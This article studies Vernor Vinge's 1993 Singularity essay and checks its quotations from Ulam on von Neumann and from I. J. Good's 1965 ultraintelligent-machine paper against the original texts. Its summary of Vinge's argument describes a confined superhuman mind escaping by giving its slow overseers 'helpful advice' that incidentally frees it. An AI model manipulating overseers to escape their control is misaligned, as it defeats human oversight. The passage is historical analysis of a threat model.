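# Vernor Vinge's 1993 Singularity Essay and Its Quotations from von Neumann and I. J. Good

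## The essay and the two passages it quotes

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) is an essay by the American mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In it he predicts that technology will produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. He calls that event the Singularity. Early in the essay he quotes two older texts to show that others had foreseen something like it. In the 1958 text, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalls a conversation with John von Neumann. In the 1965 text, the statistician I. J. Good describes an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself. Later writers on superintelligence and AI risk have often quoted the two together as the start of their tradition.

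Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. He retired in 2000 to write full-time, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry. His novella *True Names* (1981) described a visual, shared computer world three years before William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, as Kelly (1995) pointed out in *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Vinge for *Wired*. Three of Vinge's novels won the Hugo Award, one of the main prizes in science fiction.

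Ulam (1909–1984) was a Polish-born mathematician who worked on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos and devised the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. His friend von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-born American, helped found game theory and wrote an early account of the stored-program design that most computers still follow. Von Neumann left an unfinished book comparing the computer with the brain, but the sentence Vinge quotes mentions neither machines nor minds.

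Good (1916–2009) was a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and worked with him at Manchester afterwards. He later moved to the United States and became a professor at Virginia Tech.

### The argument of the essay

Vinge names four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect directly. The first three routes depend on better computer hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades, and Vinge bases most of his forecast on that trend.

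Vinge's forecast is unusually specific. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not ended as of 2026. He gave dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this sort of thing "in thirty years" for thirty years.

Vinge argues that creating an intelligence greater than our own would start a runaway process. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection lets them, because the species has to try each solution out in the world. Humans can try solutions out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge claims that a greater intelligence would repeat that jump by running the same kind of mental trial at much higher speed. It could then create still more intelligent entities, on an even shorter time scale, and he sees no reason why the process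 should stop at one round. He calls the event a singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded", and people before it cannot forecast what comes after. His definition therefore has two parts: technology creates something more intelligent than humans, and human forecasts stop working as a result.

Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against the idea that machines could think, and a minority at a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. If so, the computers of the day might have been as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it. But Vinge thought that if the Singularity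 could happen, it would. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else makes them first.

Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) made nanotechnology widely known, had argued that people could build such a machine, confine it with physical barriers or rules, and still use its results. Vinge describes this proposal as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution", and rejects it. On physical barriers, he asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house with a thin data line to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for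 the masters. The masters could ignore all the advice, but then they would have little reason to keep the prisoner.

The prisoner in the example has an ordinary human mind and differs only in speed. Vinge calls such a mind weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from a human one in quality as well as speed. To illustrate the difference, he imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubts that even a thousand dog-years would produce any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence dealt only with the weak form.

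Vinge thinks that rules built into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, would fail because of commercial competition. Any rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than one without them, and competitors would build the abler one. He mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it, and it is probably the weaker half of his case against confinement. Much of the rest of the essay is about using computers and networks to improve humans, which he calls intelligence amplification. He had hoped this would be a clearly safer path, but by the end he was sure only that it deserved consideration and might give people more options.

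### Where the quotations stand

Vinge gives both quotations right after defining the Singularity, in a short history arranged by decade. He writes that in the 1950s there were "very few who saw it", and his example is a sentence from a long memorial article that Ulam wrote for a mathematical journal. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. But Vinge adds that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary technological progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity".

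Vinge quotes Good as evidence that people in the 1960s had begun to recognise some of the implications of superhuman intelligence. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which these machines design their successors, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He adds that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". After an omission, Vinge's quotation resumes with Good's forecast that such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

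Good defines the machine as superior at everything intellectual, including design, so it follows almost automatically that it could design better machines. His claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow needs more support. Each generation would have to improve on the last by enough, and quickly enough, for the gains to build on one another, and the lines Vinge quotes do not argue for that. Vinge instead criticizes Good for not pursuing the "most disturbing consequences" of the runaway, though he thinks Good caught its essence. In Vinge's view, such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

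The history begins with Ulam and Good and then turns to science fiction, Vinge's own profession. Vinge suggests that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to stay within known science, may have felt the first concrete effects. They could once set their unknowable futures millions of years ahead, but now found that even their most careful extrapolations became unknowable in the near future. The four sources he cites for the spread of the idea from the 1960s to the 1980s include one of his own stories and his 1983 magazine column.

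### From the symposium to the 2013 reprint

Vinge presented the essay at the VISION-21 Symposium, held on 30–31 March 1993 and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. NASA published it in the symposium volume, Conference Publication 10129, usually cited as NASA CP-10129.

*Whole Earth Review*, an American magazine about tools and ideas, later published what Vinge called a "slightly changed version" of the essay in its Winter 1993 issue. A bibliographic entry for Vinge (1993), *The coming technological Singularity*, places it in volume 81, on pages 88–95. One copy of Vinge (1993), *Technological Singularity*, names the magazine and opens with an introduction by a guest editor who had invited Vinge to write on the subject. The idea had "haunted" the editor since they read Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). Another copy of Vinge (1993), *Technological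 Singularity*, has tighter sentences than the symposium text and appears to preserve the magazine's wording.

Vinge also put the essay on his page at San Diego State University. This web version lists 30 numbered sources, including Good's paper (10) and Ulam's article (27). The notice at the top mentions the *Whole Earth Review* version in the past tense, so Vinge must have written or revised at least the notice after the symposium. The notice also lets anyone copy and distribute the entire article in any medium, as long as they keep the notice on it, which must have helped the text spread.

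Vinge annotated the essay in 2003. The annotated version, Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, appeared in *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology edited by Max More and Natasha Vita-More. The anthology includes no explanation of what prompted the comments and no reference to an earlier publication of them. The 2003 date comes from Vinge's remark that "now in 2003" he still finds his range of 2005 to 2030 reasonable. He also adds what he had come to think was the strongest argument against the Singularity, that people might have all the hardware they need and still fail to organise it because software projects become too complex to manage. He distinguishes a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" over decades. In a note on Good, Vinge says he looked closely at the 1965 paper while preparing the annotations.

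The dates and titles make citations harder to trace. The text cited as "Vinge 2013" consists mostly of words from 1993, with some from 2003. A shortened title doesn't prove that someone used the magazine or the anthology, because Vinge himself lists the NASA paper as "The Technological Singularity" in the notes for his *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005).

### Vinge's "singularity" before 1993

Vinge was using the word "singularity" about a decade before the essay. In a 2008 interview published after his death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he dates it to a panel at a 1982 AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University, where he first met the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec agreed with everything except the word. He said the transition would be smooth and perfectly intelligible to somebody taking part, and that he intended to "ride that curve". This is a real objection to half of Vinge's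 definition, since it makes the failure of forecasts depend on where the observer stands. Vinge partly conceded it in the same interview, saying that if people become more intelligent along the way, the unintelligibility "may be a moot point".

Vinge had told the story of the panel once before, in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints the relevant part. He says he first used the term "technological singularity" on the panel, and then wrote about 900 words on it for *Omni*, a popular science and science fiction magazine. The column appeared in January 1983 on page 10, under the standing title "First Word". In his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) describes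 the 1993 essay as his first article on the topic, but the *Omni* column came ten years earlier.

In *Omni*, Vinge already connects the singularity to minds. He writes that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then have reached "a kind of singularity", a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Science fiction writers already feel this, he says, because to set a story more than a century ahead they need a nuclear war in between to hold progress back, or the world stops being intelligible. The image came from physics and described something nobody can see into. Vinge kept that meaning in 1995, when Kelly offered him the mathematical sense of a point where a function goes infinite. He answered that he used the word because things are "completely unknowable" beyond that point.

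The dictionary prints only about a tenth of the column, and that excerpt names neither von Neumann nor Good. The excerpt alone can't show that Vinge mentioned no forerunners in 1983. *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) reproduces the magazine page as a scan, so the full column can be checked there. Vinge's own account in *Locus* suggests that he turned to forerunners later. He says that NASA asked him for a talk in "'92 or '93", and that in the essay he wrote for it he "also tried to look at precursors".

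### Before citing either passage as a warning about AI

Before calling either passage an early warning about AI, a careful writer would check whether it is about AI, whether it is a warning, what its date is, and who said it.

Ulam's sentence, as Vinge prints it, mentions neither machines nor any nonhuman intelligence, so a claim that it is about AI needs support from the rest of Ulam's article or from von Neumann's own work. Ulam is paraphrasing a conversation, so the sentence should not be quoted as von Neumann's own words. Ulam published it in 1958, a year after von Neumann's death, and the sentence does not date the conversation. Orban places von Neumann's idea in the 1940s without giving a source. The statement that human affairs could not continue as we know them could be read as a warning, but it could also express simple wonder.

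Good's passage is clearly about machines more intelligent than people. Whether it is a warning depends largely on the proviso about docility and on how much weight Good gives to control in the rest of his paper, which cannot be judged from the quoted lines. The cut before the final sentence also matters, because Vinge's readers cannot tell how much text separates the proviso from the forecast. Anyone who credits Good with foresight should also mention that his forecast was wrong, since the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Writers who have read neither original should cite Vinge and specify the version.

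## Checking the von Neumann quotation against Ulam's obituary

The sentence that Vinge quotes is at the foot of page 5 of Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). The 49-page article appeared in May 1958 in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, alongside specialists' articles on von Neumann's work in quantum theory, games, automata and other fields. Ulam wrote the general account of von Neumann's life and work, drawing on what he describes as 25 years of acquaintance and friendship.

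Ulam writes that "One conversation centered on the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in how people live. He says this "gives the appearance" of heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vinge's web text reproduces all 44 words of Ulam's sentence in order, though his reference list gives the wrong title for the article. Any fault in the quotation therefore lies in how Vinge introduces it and in what later readers take it to be.

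### The surrounding page

The sentence about the singularity is part of a character sketch of von Neumann. Ulam has just described von Neumann's lack of confidence beside mathematicians who seemed to grasp new truths by intuition. He then says that von Neumann knew how much mathematicians rely on taste to judge their work, and that he once worried society might come to value abstract science less. Ulam quotes him directly as saying that the interests of humanity may change and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". The sentence about the singularity follows and ends the paragraph. The next paragraph, at the top of page 6, is about von Neumann's sense of humour.

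In that setting, the sentence reads most naturally as continuing the worry about science. If technology changes human life enough, people may stop caring about what mathematicians care about. Ulam doesn't state the connection, though, and may simply have put two remarks about the future side by side.

Neither paragraph mentions computers. Ulam discusses them some 25 pages later, saying that electronic machines calculate many thousands of times faster than people working by hand. He also says that the study of automata, a general theory covering both machines and organisms, promises to let mathematicians formalise the workings of the nervous system, "perhaps at first on an extremely simplified level". He comes no closer to discussing machine intelligence, and he never suggests that a machine might surpass the human mind or links automata to the conversation on page 5. He links the transformation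 of society to nuclear energy instead, reporting on page 39 that von Neumann strongly believed its release would change society more profoundly than any earlier technological discovery.

### What Ulam attributes to von Neumann

Ulam's main clause reports what a conversation was about. He does not write that von Neumann said, believed or predicted anything, and he names no other speaker, place or year. Von Neumann must have taken part, because the whole passage describes his conversation. Ulam was very probably the other speaker, but this is an inference, since he does not write "I remember" or "he told me" here, as he does elsewhere in the article.

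Ulam mentions the singularity in a relative clause after a comma, beginning "which gives". English writers often use such a clause to add a comment of their own. If someone reports that two farmers discussed the harvest, which was poor, the farmers may or may not have called it poor. Ulam also writes "gives", where "gave" would have tied the description to the conversation. He may be reporting a conclusion that the speakers reached, or he may be describing their subject in his own terms years afterwards, in which case nobody in the conversation need have mentioned a singularity. But the image is striking enough that it could well be why Ulam remembered the conversation.

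In two other stories, Ulam makes clear who said what. On page 20 he recalls telling von Neumann of his fear of "a sort of Malthusian divergence", in which science and technology grow geometrically while mathematics grows only arithmetically. Von Neumann replied that this might happen, and both men ended up hoping that mathematics would keep its hold on the exact sciences. On page 38 von Neumann tells Ulam that a planned thermonuclear calculation will probably need more arithmetical steps than the human race has ever performed. The two then notice that the world's schoolchildren do more multiplications than that in a few years. On page 5, Ulam puts quotation marks around the remark about humanity's interests but not around the sentence that follows it.

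Ulam's article is evidence that von Neumann took part in a conversation about accelerating technology and its effect on human life, but not that the sentence was his or that he was the first to use "singularity" in this sense. The conversation could have happened at any time between the early 1930s and von Neumann's death, and nothing in the article favours Orban's date in the 1940s. Vinge's heading of "the 1950s" is reliable only as the decade in which the article was published.

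Vinge introduces the sentence by writing that Ulam "paraphrased John von Neumann as saying" it. "Paraphrased" correctly indicates that the wording is not von Neumann's, but "as saying" is an overstatement, because Ulam reports a subject of conversation and attributes no statement to anyone. This does little harm in Vinge's essay, where the words "One conversation centered on" follow immediately and an attentive reader can see that the introduction does not quite fit.

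Removing those four words does more harm. Robert Smith's *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes* discusses a *Forbes* article by Rob Toews that attributed the sentence to von Neumann and dated it 1958. In the version Smith reproduces, the quotation starts at "The ever accelerating progress", and "which gives" has become "give" because the shortened sentence needed a main verb. Those two edits turn a report of what a conversation was about into a prediction. Smith points out that von Neumann died in 1957 and that Ulam wrote the words, though Smith too calls them a paraphrase of von Neumann. It would be more accurate to write that Ulam, in 1958, recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology, which Ulam described as seeming to approach "some essential singularity". A writer who wants von Neumann's own words about the human future can quote the preceding sentence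 of the obituary, where Ulam at least presents them as direct speech.

### The draft that Ulam sent to Oppenheimer

An earlier typescript of the article survives in the archives of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor since 1933. Ulam sent it to the Institute's director, Robert Oppenheimer, and their letters are in the same file, Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). On 30 December 1957 Ulam called the text a "tentative and preliminary first draft". He had written it in haste to meet the *Bulletin*'s deadline and had not yet corrected it, and he asked what he should omit or add. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January 1958 that he liked the alternation between the intimate and the formal and "would not change a word".

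Ulam changed a good many. The draft had a heading for economics with nothing under it, and blanks where the names of other contributors would go. The *Bulletin* received the article on 8 February 1958, forty days after Ulam's letter and a year to the day after von Neumann's death. A collation, or word-by-word comparison, of the passages near the sentence turns up these differences:

| Draft, December 1957 | Print, May 1958 |
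|---|---|
| powers of "divination of new truths" | powers of "intuition of new truths" |
| a statement "true in the vacuous set" | a statement "true only in the vacuous set" |
| "a sort of analytic prolongation" | "a sort of analytic continuation" |
| "a very good linguist" | "an excellent linguist" |
| no mention of the American Civil War | a trip past Civil War battlefields, whose smallest features von Neumann knew |
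| the singularity sentence, on page 8 | the same 44 words, on page 5 |

The wording therefore existed by the end of 1957, and no editor at the *Bulletin* added it. It also survived a revision that changed single words in the sentences around it, so it is unlikely to be a hasty slip. The draft gives no further evidence about the conversation itself, because Ulam wrote both versions, a few weeks apart. Oppenheimer knew von Neumann well, but he praised the article as a whole, and nothing suggests that he had heard the conversation.

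Two later recollections by Ulam add nothing to the account on page 5. In his memoir, *Adventures of a mathematician*, Ulam (1991) recalls that he once planned a book on von Neumann's scientific life, and describes his continuing surprise that a few scribbles on a blackboard could "change the course of human affairs". He is writing about the power of abstract ideas, and mentions neither the conversation nor a singularity there. Ulam also reminisced with the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, in an exchange reproduced on the history of mathematics site MacTutor as *Ulam and Rota discuss von Neumann*. Asked about food, he recalls that von Neumann ate voluminously and would suddenly leave his guests to go upstairs and write. A writer who claims to know when the conversation took place, or what else the two men said, would need another account of it.

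### What an essential singularity is

Readers of the *Bulletin* would have recognised "essential singularity" as a technical term from complex analysis, the study of functions of a complex number z. Such a number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it marks a point in a plane. An isolated singularity is a point where a function breaks down even though it behaves well at every nearby point.

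The simplest serious breakdown is a pole, and the standard example is 1/z at zero. The modulus (size) of 1/z is 1 divided by the distance from z to zero, so it grows without bound as z approaches zero, at the same rate from every direction. The breakdown is easy to repair, because multiplying 1/z by z leaves the constant 1.

The function e^(1/z) also breaks down at zero, but far less neatly. Let z lie at distance r from zero, in a direction that makes an angle θ with the positive real axis. Then the real part of 1/z is cos θ / r, and the size of the function is

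|e^(1/z)| = e^(cos θ / r).

If z approaches from the right, cos θ is 1 and the function grows without bound, reaching about 22,000 at a distance of 0.1 and about 485 million at a distance of 0.05. If it approaches from the left, cos θ is −1 and the function shrinks towards zero. Along the imaginary axis, cos θ is 0, so the modulus stays at 1 while the value moves around the unit circle faster and faster without converging.

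Multiplying by z or any higher power of z doesn't repair this. The singularity is essential because the function is the sum of the series 1 + 1/z + 1/(2z²) + 1/(6z³) + …, which has infinitely many terms with z in the denominator, and no power of z can cancel all those denominators.

The function e^(1/z) equals 1 at every point z = 1/(2πik), where i is the square root of −1 and k is any whole number except 0. These points approach zero as k grows. The same happens with every other value except 0, which the function never takes. The French mathematician Émile Picard proved in the nineteenth century that in any disc around an essential singularity, however small, the function takes every value infinitely often, with at most one exception.

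If Ulam meant the term strictly, he was describing a point near which no trend can be relied on. Growth that becomes infinite at a definite date would usually have a pole there. For example, a quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its square follows a curve of the form 1/(T − t), which has a pole at time T. Exponential growth speeds up forever but has no singularity at any finite date, so "ever accelerating progress" does not by itself lead to a singularity of any kind. The strict meaning is close to Vinge's use of "singularity" for a point beyond which things become unknowable.

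The comparison is limited, however. The behaviour of e^(1/z) is strange largely because z can approach zero from many directions, whereas time approaches a future date from only one. If t is time and the singularity lies at t = 0, then e^(1/t) falls smoothly to zero as the date approaches, with no final acceleration, while e^(−1/t) shoots upwards. "Essential" in "some essential singularity" can also easily be read in its everyday sense of "fundamental". Ulam probably enjoyed the echo of the technical term without intending a mathematical model.

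### Whose metaphor it was

On the next page Ulam uses another term from complex analysis, writing that von Neumann's encyclopedic knowledge of history shaped his view of future events "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first known. For example, the series 1 + z + z² + … has a finite sum only when z is within distance 1 of zero, where the sum equals 1/(1 − z). That formula is defined everywhere except at z = 1, and it is the only well-behaved extension of the series to the rest of the plane. In Ulam's image, the known past is the original region and the forecast is the extension.

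Ulam writes that von Neumann's forecasts were mostly right about the politics that led to the Second World War and about military events during it. After the war, von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam suspected that he took too exclusively rational a view of historical events.

The singularity image fits the continuation image: if history is a function and forecasting continues it, a singularity is a point where the forecaster cannot simply carry on. The continuation image is clearly Ulam's, which makes it more likely that the singularity is his too. The similar wording of "could not continue" and "continuation" is weaker evidence, because Ulam wrote "prolongation" in the draft and changed it to "continuation" only when he revised it. The idea was the same in both versions.

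Other phrases also suggest that the wording is Ulam's. He uses "history of the race" again on page 39, in his account of von Neumann's view of nuclear energy, and "human affairs" in his memoir. He liked to describe ordinary things mathematically, and wrote that von Neumann walked in small steps "with considerable random acceleration". Ulam also says the comparison of technology with Malthusian growth was his own.

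But there is also good evidence that the singularity image was von Neumann's. Almost immediately after the disputed sentence, Ulam writes that von Neumann could make ironical comments on historical or social phenomena "with a mathematician's formulation". A singularity in human history would be a very good example, and remembering it might even have led Ulam on to the subject of humour. The exact wording is most likely Ulam's, but the image could have come from either man.

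### Von Neumann's own essay on technology

Von Neumann's essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in *Fortune* in June 1955, is a better source for his considered view of accelerating technology than the conversation Ulam recounts. In the essay, von Neumann, then a member of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, tried to describe the dangers of the next quarter-century.

Ulam summarises a small part of the essay on page 30, which gives a rare chance to check one of his paraphrases. According to Ulam, von Neumann speculated about using nuclear energy to change the circulation of the atmosphere on the scale of "the great globe itself". Von Neumann does predict climate control in the essay, but he describes doing it by spreading thin layers of coloured matter over ice, or in the air above it, so that the earth keeps more of the sun's heat. He does not propose using nuclear energy.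 He uses the phrase about the globe, which comes from Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, for the effects of modern technology in general. Ulam has combined separate parts of the essay. The mistake is minor, but he made it about a printed text he could have checked, and for the conversation on page 5 he had only his memory.

Von Neumann begins the essay by arguing that industry had made energy cheaper, control easier and communication faster, which sped up large operations. People used the speed to do larger things over larger areas in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times, habits and other physical and psychological factors fix most time scales. For about 150 years this expansion worked as a safety valve, because there was always more territory to absorb the strain. By 1955 technology was acting on the earth as a whole, and there was no room left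 to expand.

The limit he describes is therefore a limit on space, and he says explicitly that it is not a limit on technological progress "as such". Progress was still speeding up, and he expected that to continue. But he thought existing nations would soon be too small for their technology, and as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

He rejected banning dangerous technologies, writing that "for progress there is no cure." He argued that useful and harmful techniques were too closely related to separate, and that whoever broke a ban would gain a military advantage. Only a world authority could enforce a ban, and if one strong enough to do so existed, nations would already have solved their problems.

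The essay discusses computers under automation. Von Neumann describes machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes that perform many millions of "regulated, preplanned actions per second" and make only a few errors in a day or week. He expected people to use them for scientific calculation, industrial control, and logistical and economic planning. He called overall progress in communicating information "explosive". Another of his articles, *Defense in Atomic War*, estimates that the capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, or grown about a thousandfold in ten years. Although he knew how fast the hardware was improving, the essay describes no machine that thinks better than a person or designs its successor. His example of something that might make the nuclear danger of the 1950s seem simple is control of the climate.

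Some of this comes close to Ulam's sentence. Von Neumann writes that nobody can say when or how the crisis will end, or "to what state of affairs it will yield". He adds that most early guesses about the social effects of new technology turn out wrong. But he answers the question in his title with guarded hope, saying that the human species had come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble", and would need patience, flexibility and intelligence to do it again.

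If the conversation took place in the 1950s, von Neumann's 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?" is the best guide to what he meant. The "human affairs, as we know them" that could not continue would then be the affairs of separate nations, each with its own territory and right to make war. An earlier conversation might have had a different subject, possibly machines, given his work on automata. But Vinge's argument requires thought that is faster than human thought, and in 1955 von Neumann still treated human reaction times as fixed.

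## Checking the Good quotation against the 1965 paper

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in full, but he assembled the Good quotation from two passages about 45 pages apart. Both come from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which runs from page 31 to 88 in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers* (1965). The first passage opens section 2 on page 33. The second follows a short preamble in section 9, the conclusions, which begins on page 78. Vinge's source list gives the page range of the whole paper but no page for either passage.

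Good had presented the material in talks at the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1962 and at an engineering conference in January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964, so the text slightly predates the 1965 volume. Some citations list the same article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, as Good (1966), with the same page numbers.

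A collation of Vinge's web text with the paper turns up these differences:

| Good's paper | Vinge's web text |
|---|---|
| "of any man however clever" | "of any any man however clever" |
| "left far behind (see for example refs. [22], [34], [44])" | "left far behind" |
| two sentences about science fiction, the rest of section 2, all of sections 3 to 8, and the preamble to the conclusions | three dots on a line of their own |
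| "need make, since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion.'" | "need make." |
| "This will transform society in an unimaginable way." | nothing |

The doubled "any" is a typo that misleads nobody. It also appears in *What is the Singularity?*, another copy of Vinge's essay, which lists Good's paper as source 11 instead of 10.

Vinge also puts underscores around "last" in "the last invention", a common way to mark italics in plain text. The word is unmarked in plain-text copies of the transcription that Robert Bradbury edited for the web in 1999, but those copies show no italics anywhere, even in book titles, so they are no evidence that Vinge added the emphasis. The claim is the same with or without italics, but a careful writer would check the printed paper, the only way to tell whether the emphasis is Good's, before adding "emphasis in original" or "emphasis added".

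### The references after "left far behind"

Vinge drops the bracketed references without marking the omission. All three are to Good's own work:

- Reference 22 is his review of a book by Douglas Hartree, a British physicist and pioneer of computing, in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* for 1951.
- Reference 34 is Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture dated 2 June 1959 that IBM printed as number RC-115 in its research series. Good was then working for the Royal Naval Scientific Service.
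- Reference 44 is his essay "The social implications of artificial intelligence", on pages 192–198 of *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology that he edited with A. J. Mayne and John Maynard Smith. Good dates the book 1963.

Writers often leave references out of a quotation, and here the omission hides the age of the idea without changing the argument. Vinge places Good in the 1960s, but Good cites his work from 1951 and 1959. His 1959 lecture already describes machines designing better machines and an "explosion" that could end in Utopia or in human extermination. The case for 1951 is weaker, because Good cites these items with "see for example", which doesn't show how much of the argument each contains. Dating the intelligence explosion to 1951 would require checking the Hartree review first.

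The references also show that Good did not cite another scientist for the idea. He credits a different kind of source in his next two sentences, which are the first text Vinge's ellipsis replaces.

### Science fiction and the price of the machine

Good finds it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", and adds that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. "This point" probably means the intelligence explosion, though it could mean the need for a docile machine, which he has just mentioned. Two paragraphs later he complains that highly intelligent people can overlook the explosion, and he does not return to docility.

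Omitting these sentences doesn't change the argument, but including them would have helped Vinge. Good's remark lends some support to Vinge's suggestion that science fiction writers felt the coming change first, and Good, a statistician, had no novels of his own to promote.

The intelligent person Good has in mind is B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good agrees that a machine of ordinary intelligence would not be worth its cost. But he thinks it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. That machine would also bring about the intelligence explosion, so Bowden's comparison with ordinary brains would no longer apply.

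The quoted paragraph opens a section called "Ultraintelligent Machines and Their Value", in which Good asks whether an ultraintelligent machine would be worth its high cost. He cites the economist C. F. Carter's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and uses that amount as a unit. He suggests that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely.

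Good then estimated that, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron, simulating all the neurons in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes" (a thousandth of a keynes, or about £100 million), but thought this much would be justified if the chance of success were about 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. (Bradbury's transcription omits the minus sign, but the exponent must be negative because a probability can't exceed 1.) A 10⁻⁸ chance of gaining a million keynes has an expected value of a hundredth of a keynes, ten times the stake.

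That calculation has a serious gap: it omits the chance that a working machine turns out badly, which Good does not estimate. He has just written that the machine's value is enormous "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that it could be enormously harmful, and he names the possibility that the human race will become redundant. If a project can succeed technically and still do vast harm, the chance of success is not enough to decide whether to pay for it.

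Good then asks whether a machine could feel pain, and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine when it becomes obsolete. He expects people to fear and respect such machines, and perhaps even love them. He covers all this in one paragraph, so Vinge's complaint that Good does not pursue the "most disturbing consequences" of the runaway is fair to this paper, although the extract omits the consequences Good does mention.

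### The theory of the brain

Most of the text replaced by the dots is a theory of how the brain remembers and understands. Good thought that nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without first learning more about how people think, how their brains work, or both. He expected the first such machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, and wanted to know how that network should work.

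Good starts from the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that the brain thinks with "cell assemblies". An assembly is a group of many neurons that fire together for up to about half a second and inhibit the rest of the cortex, so that no other assembly can be very active at the same time. A familiar word often has an assembly of its own. Good adds that when an assembly tires and breaks up, smaller and more tightly connected groups inside it, which he calls subassemblies, stay active, typically for about ten seconds. They serve as short-term memory and help determine which assembly fires next.

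Good illustrates this with people who can recite hundreds of digits of π. Suppose the brain has one assembly for each digit. The assembly for 6 alone cannot determine the next digit, because different digits follow 6 at different places. But the run 415926 might occur only once in the stretch the person has learned, and the next digit there is 5. When the reciter reaches the 6, subassemblies from all six digits are still active. Those from earlier digits have had longer to fade, so the mixture records both the digits and their order, which is enough to set off the assembly for 5.

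To estimate how much of the cortex one assembly uses, Good borrows from a method of indexing documents on punched cards. Each index term is a pattern of v holes, chosen at random from N positions, and a card carries the patterns of m terms on top of one another. A given position stays unpunched with probability

(1 − v/N)^m.

The greatest variety of cards is possible when half the positions are punched. Setting the expression equal to ½ gives

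v/N = 1 − 2^(−1/m).

Good takes m as 20, because people can usually identify something with twenty questions, and this makes v/N about 1/30. By analogy, the assembly for a word would occupy about a thirtieth of the cortex. He says this estimate is not much better than a guess.

By this figure, two unrelated assemblies would share about 1/900 of the cortex by chance, and each extra assembly would divide the shared part by another 30. Good allows five billion neurons for the cortex, so six assemblies would have about seven neurons in common, and seven assemblies would have fewer than one. He concludes that the brain can physically record connections among only about six or seven ideas at once. He does not think this is a serious handicap, since statisticians usually find that they can ignore more complicated interactions.

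Recall, in this theory, resembles looking for a document with index terms. A clue makes some memories more probable, and the brain retrieves a memory that the clues jointly favour. If D is the memory, W₁ to Wₘ are the clues, and the clues are independent of one another, then

log P(D | W₁, …, Wₘ) = log P(D) + I(D : W₁) + … + I(D : Wₘ).

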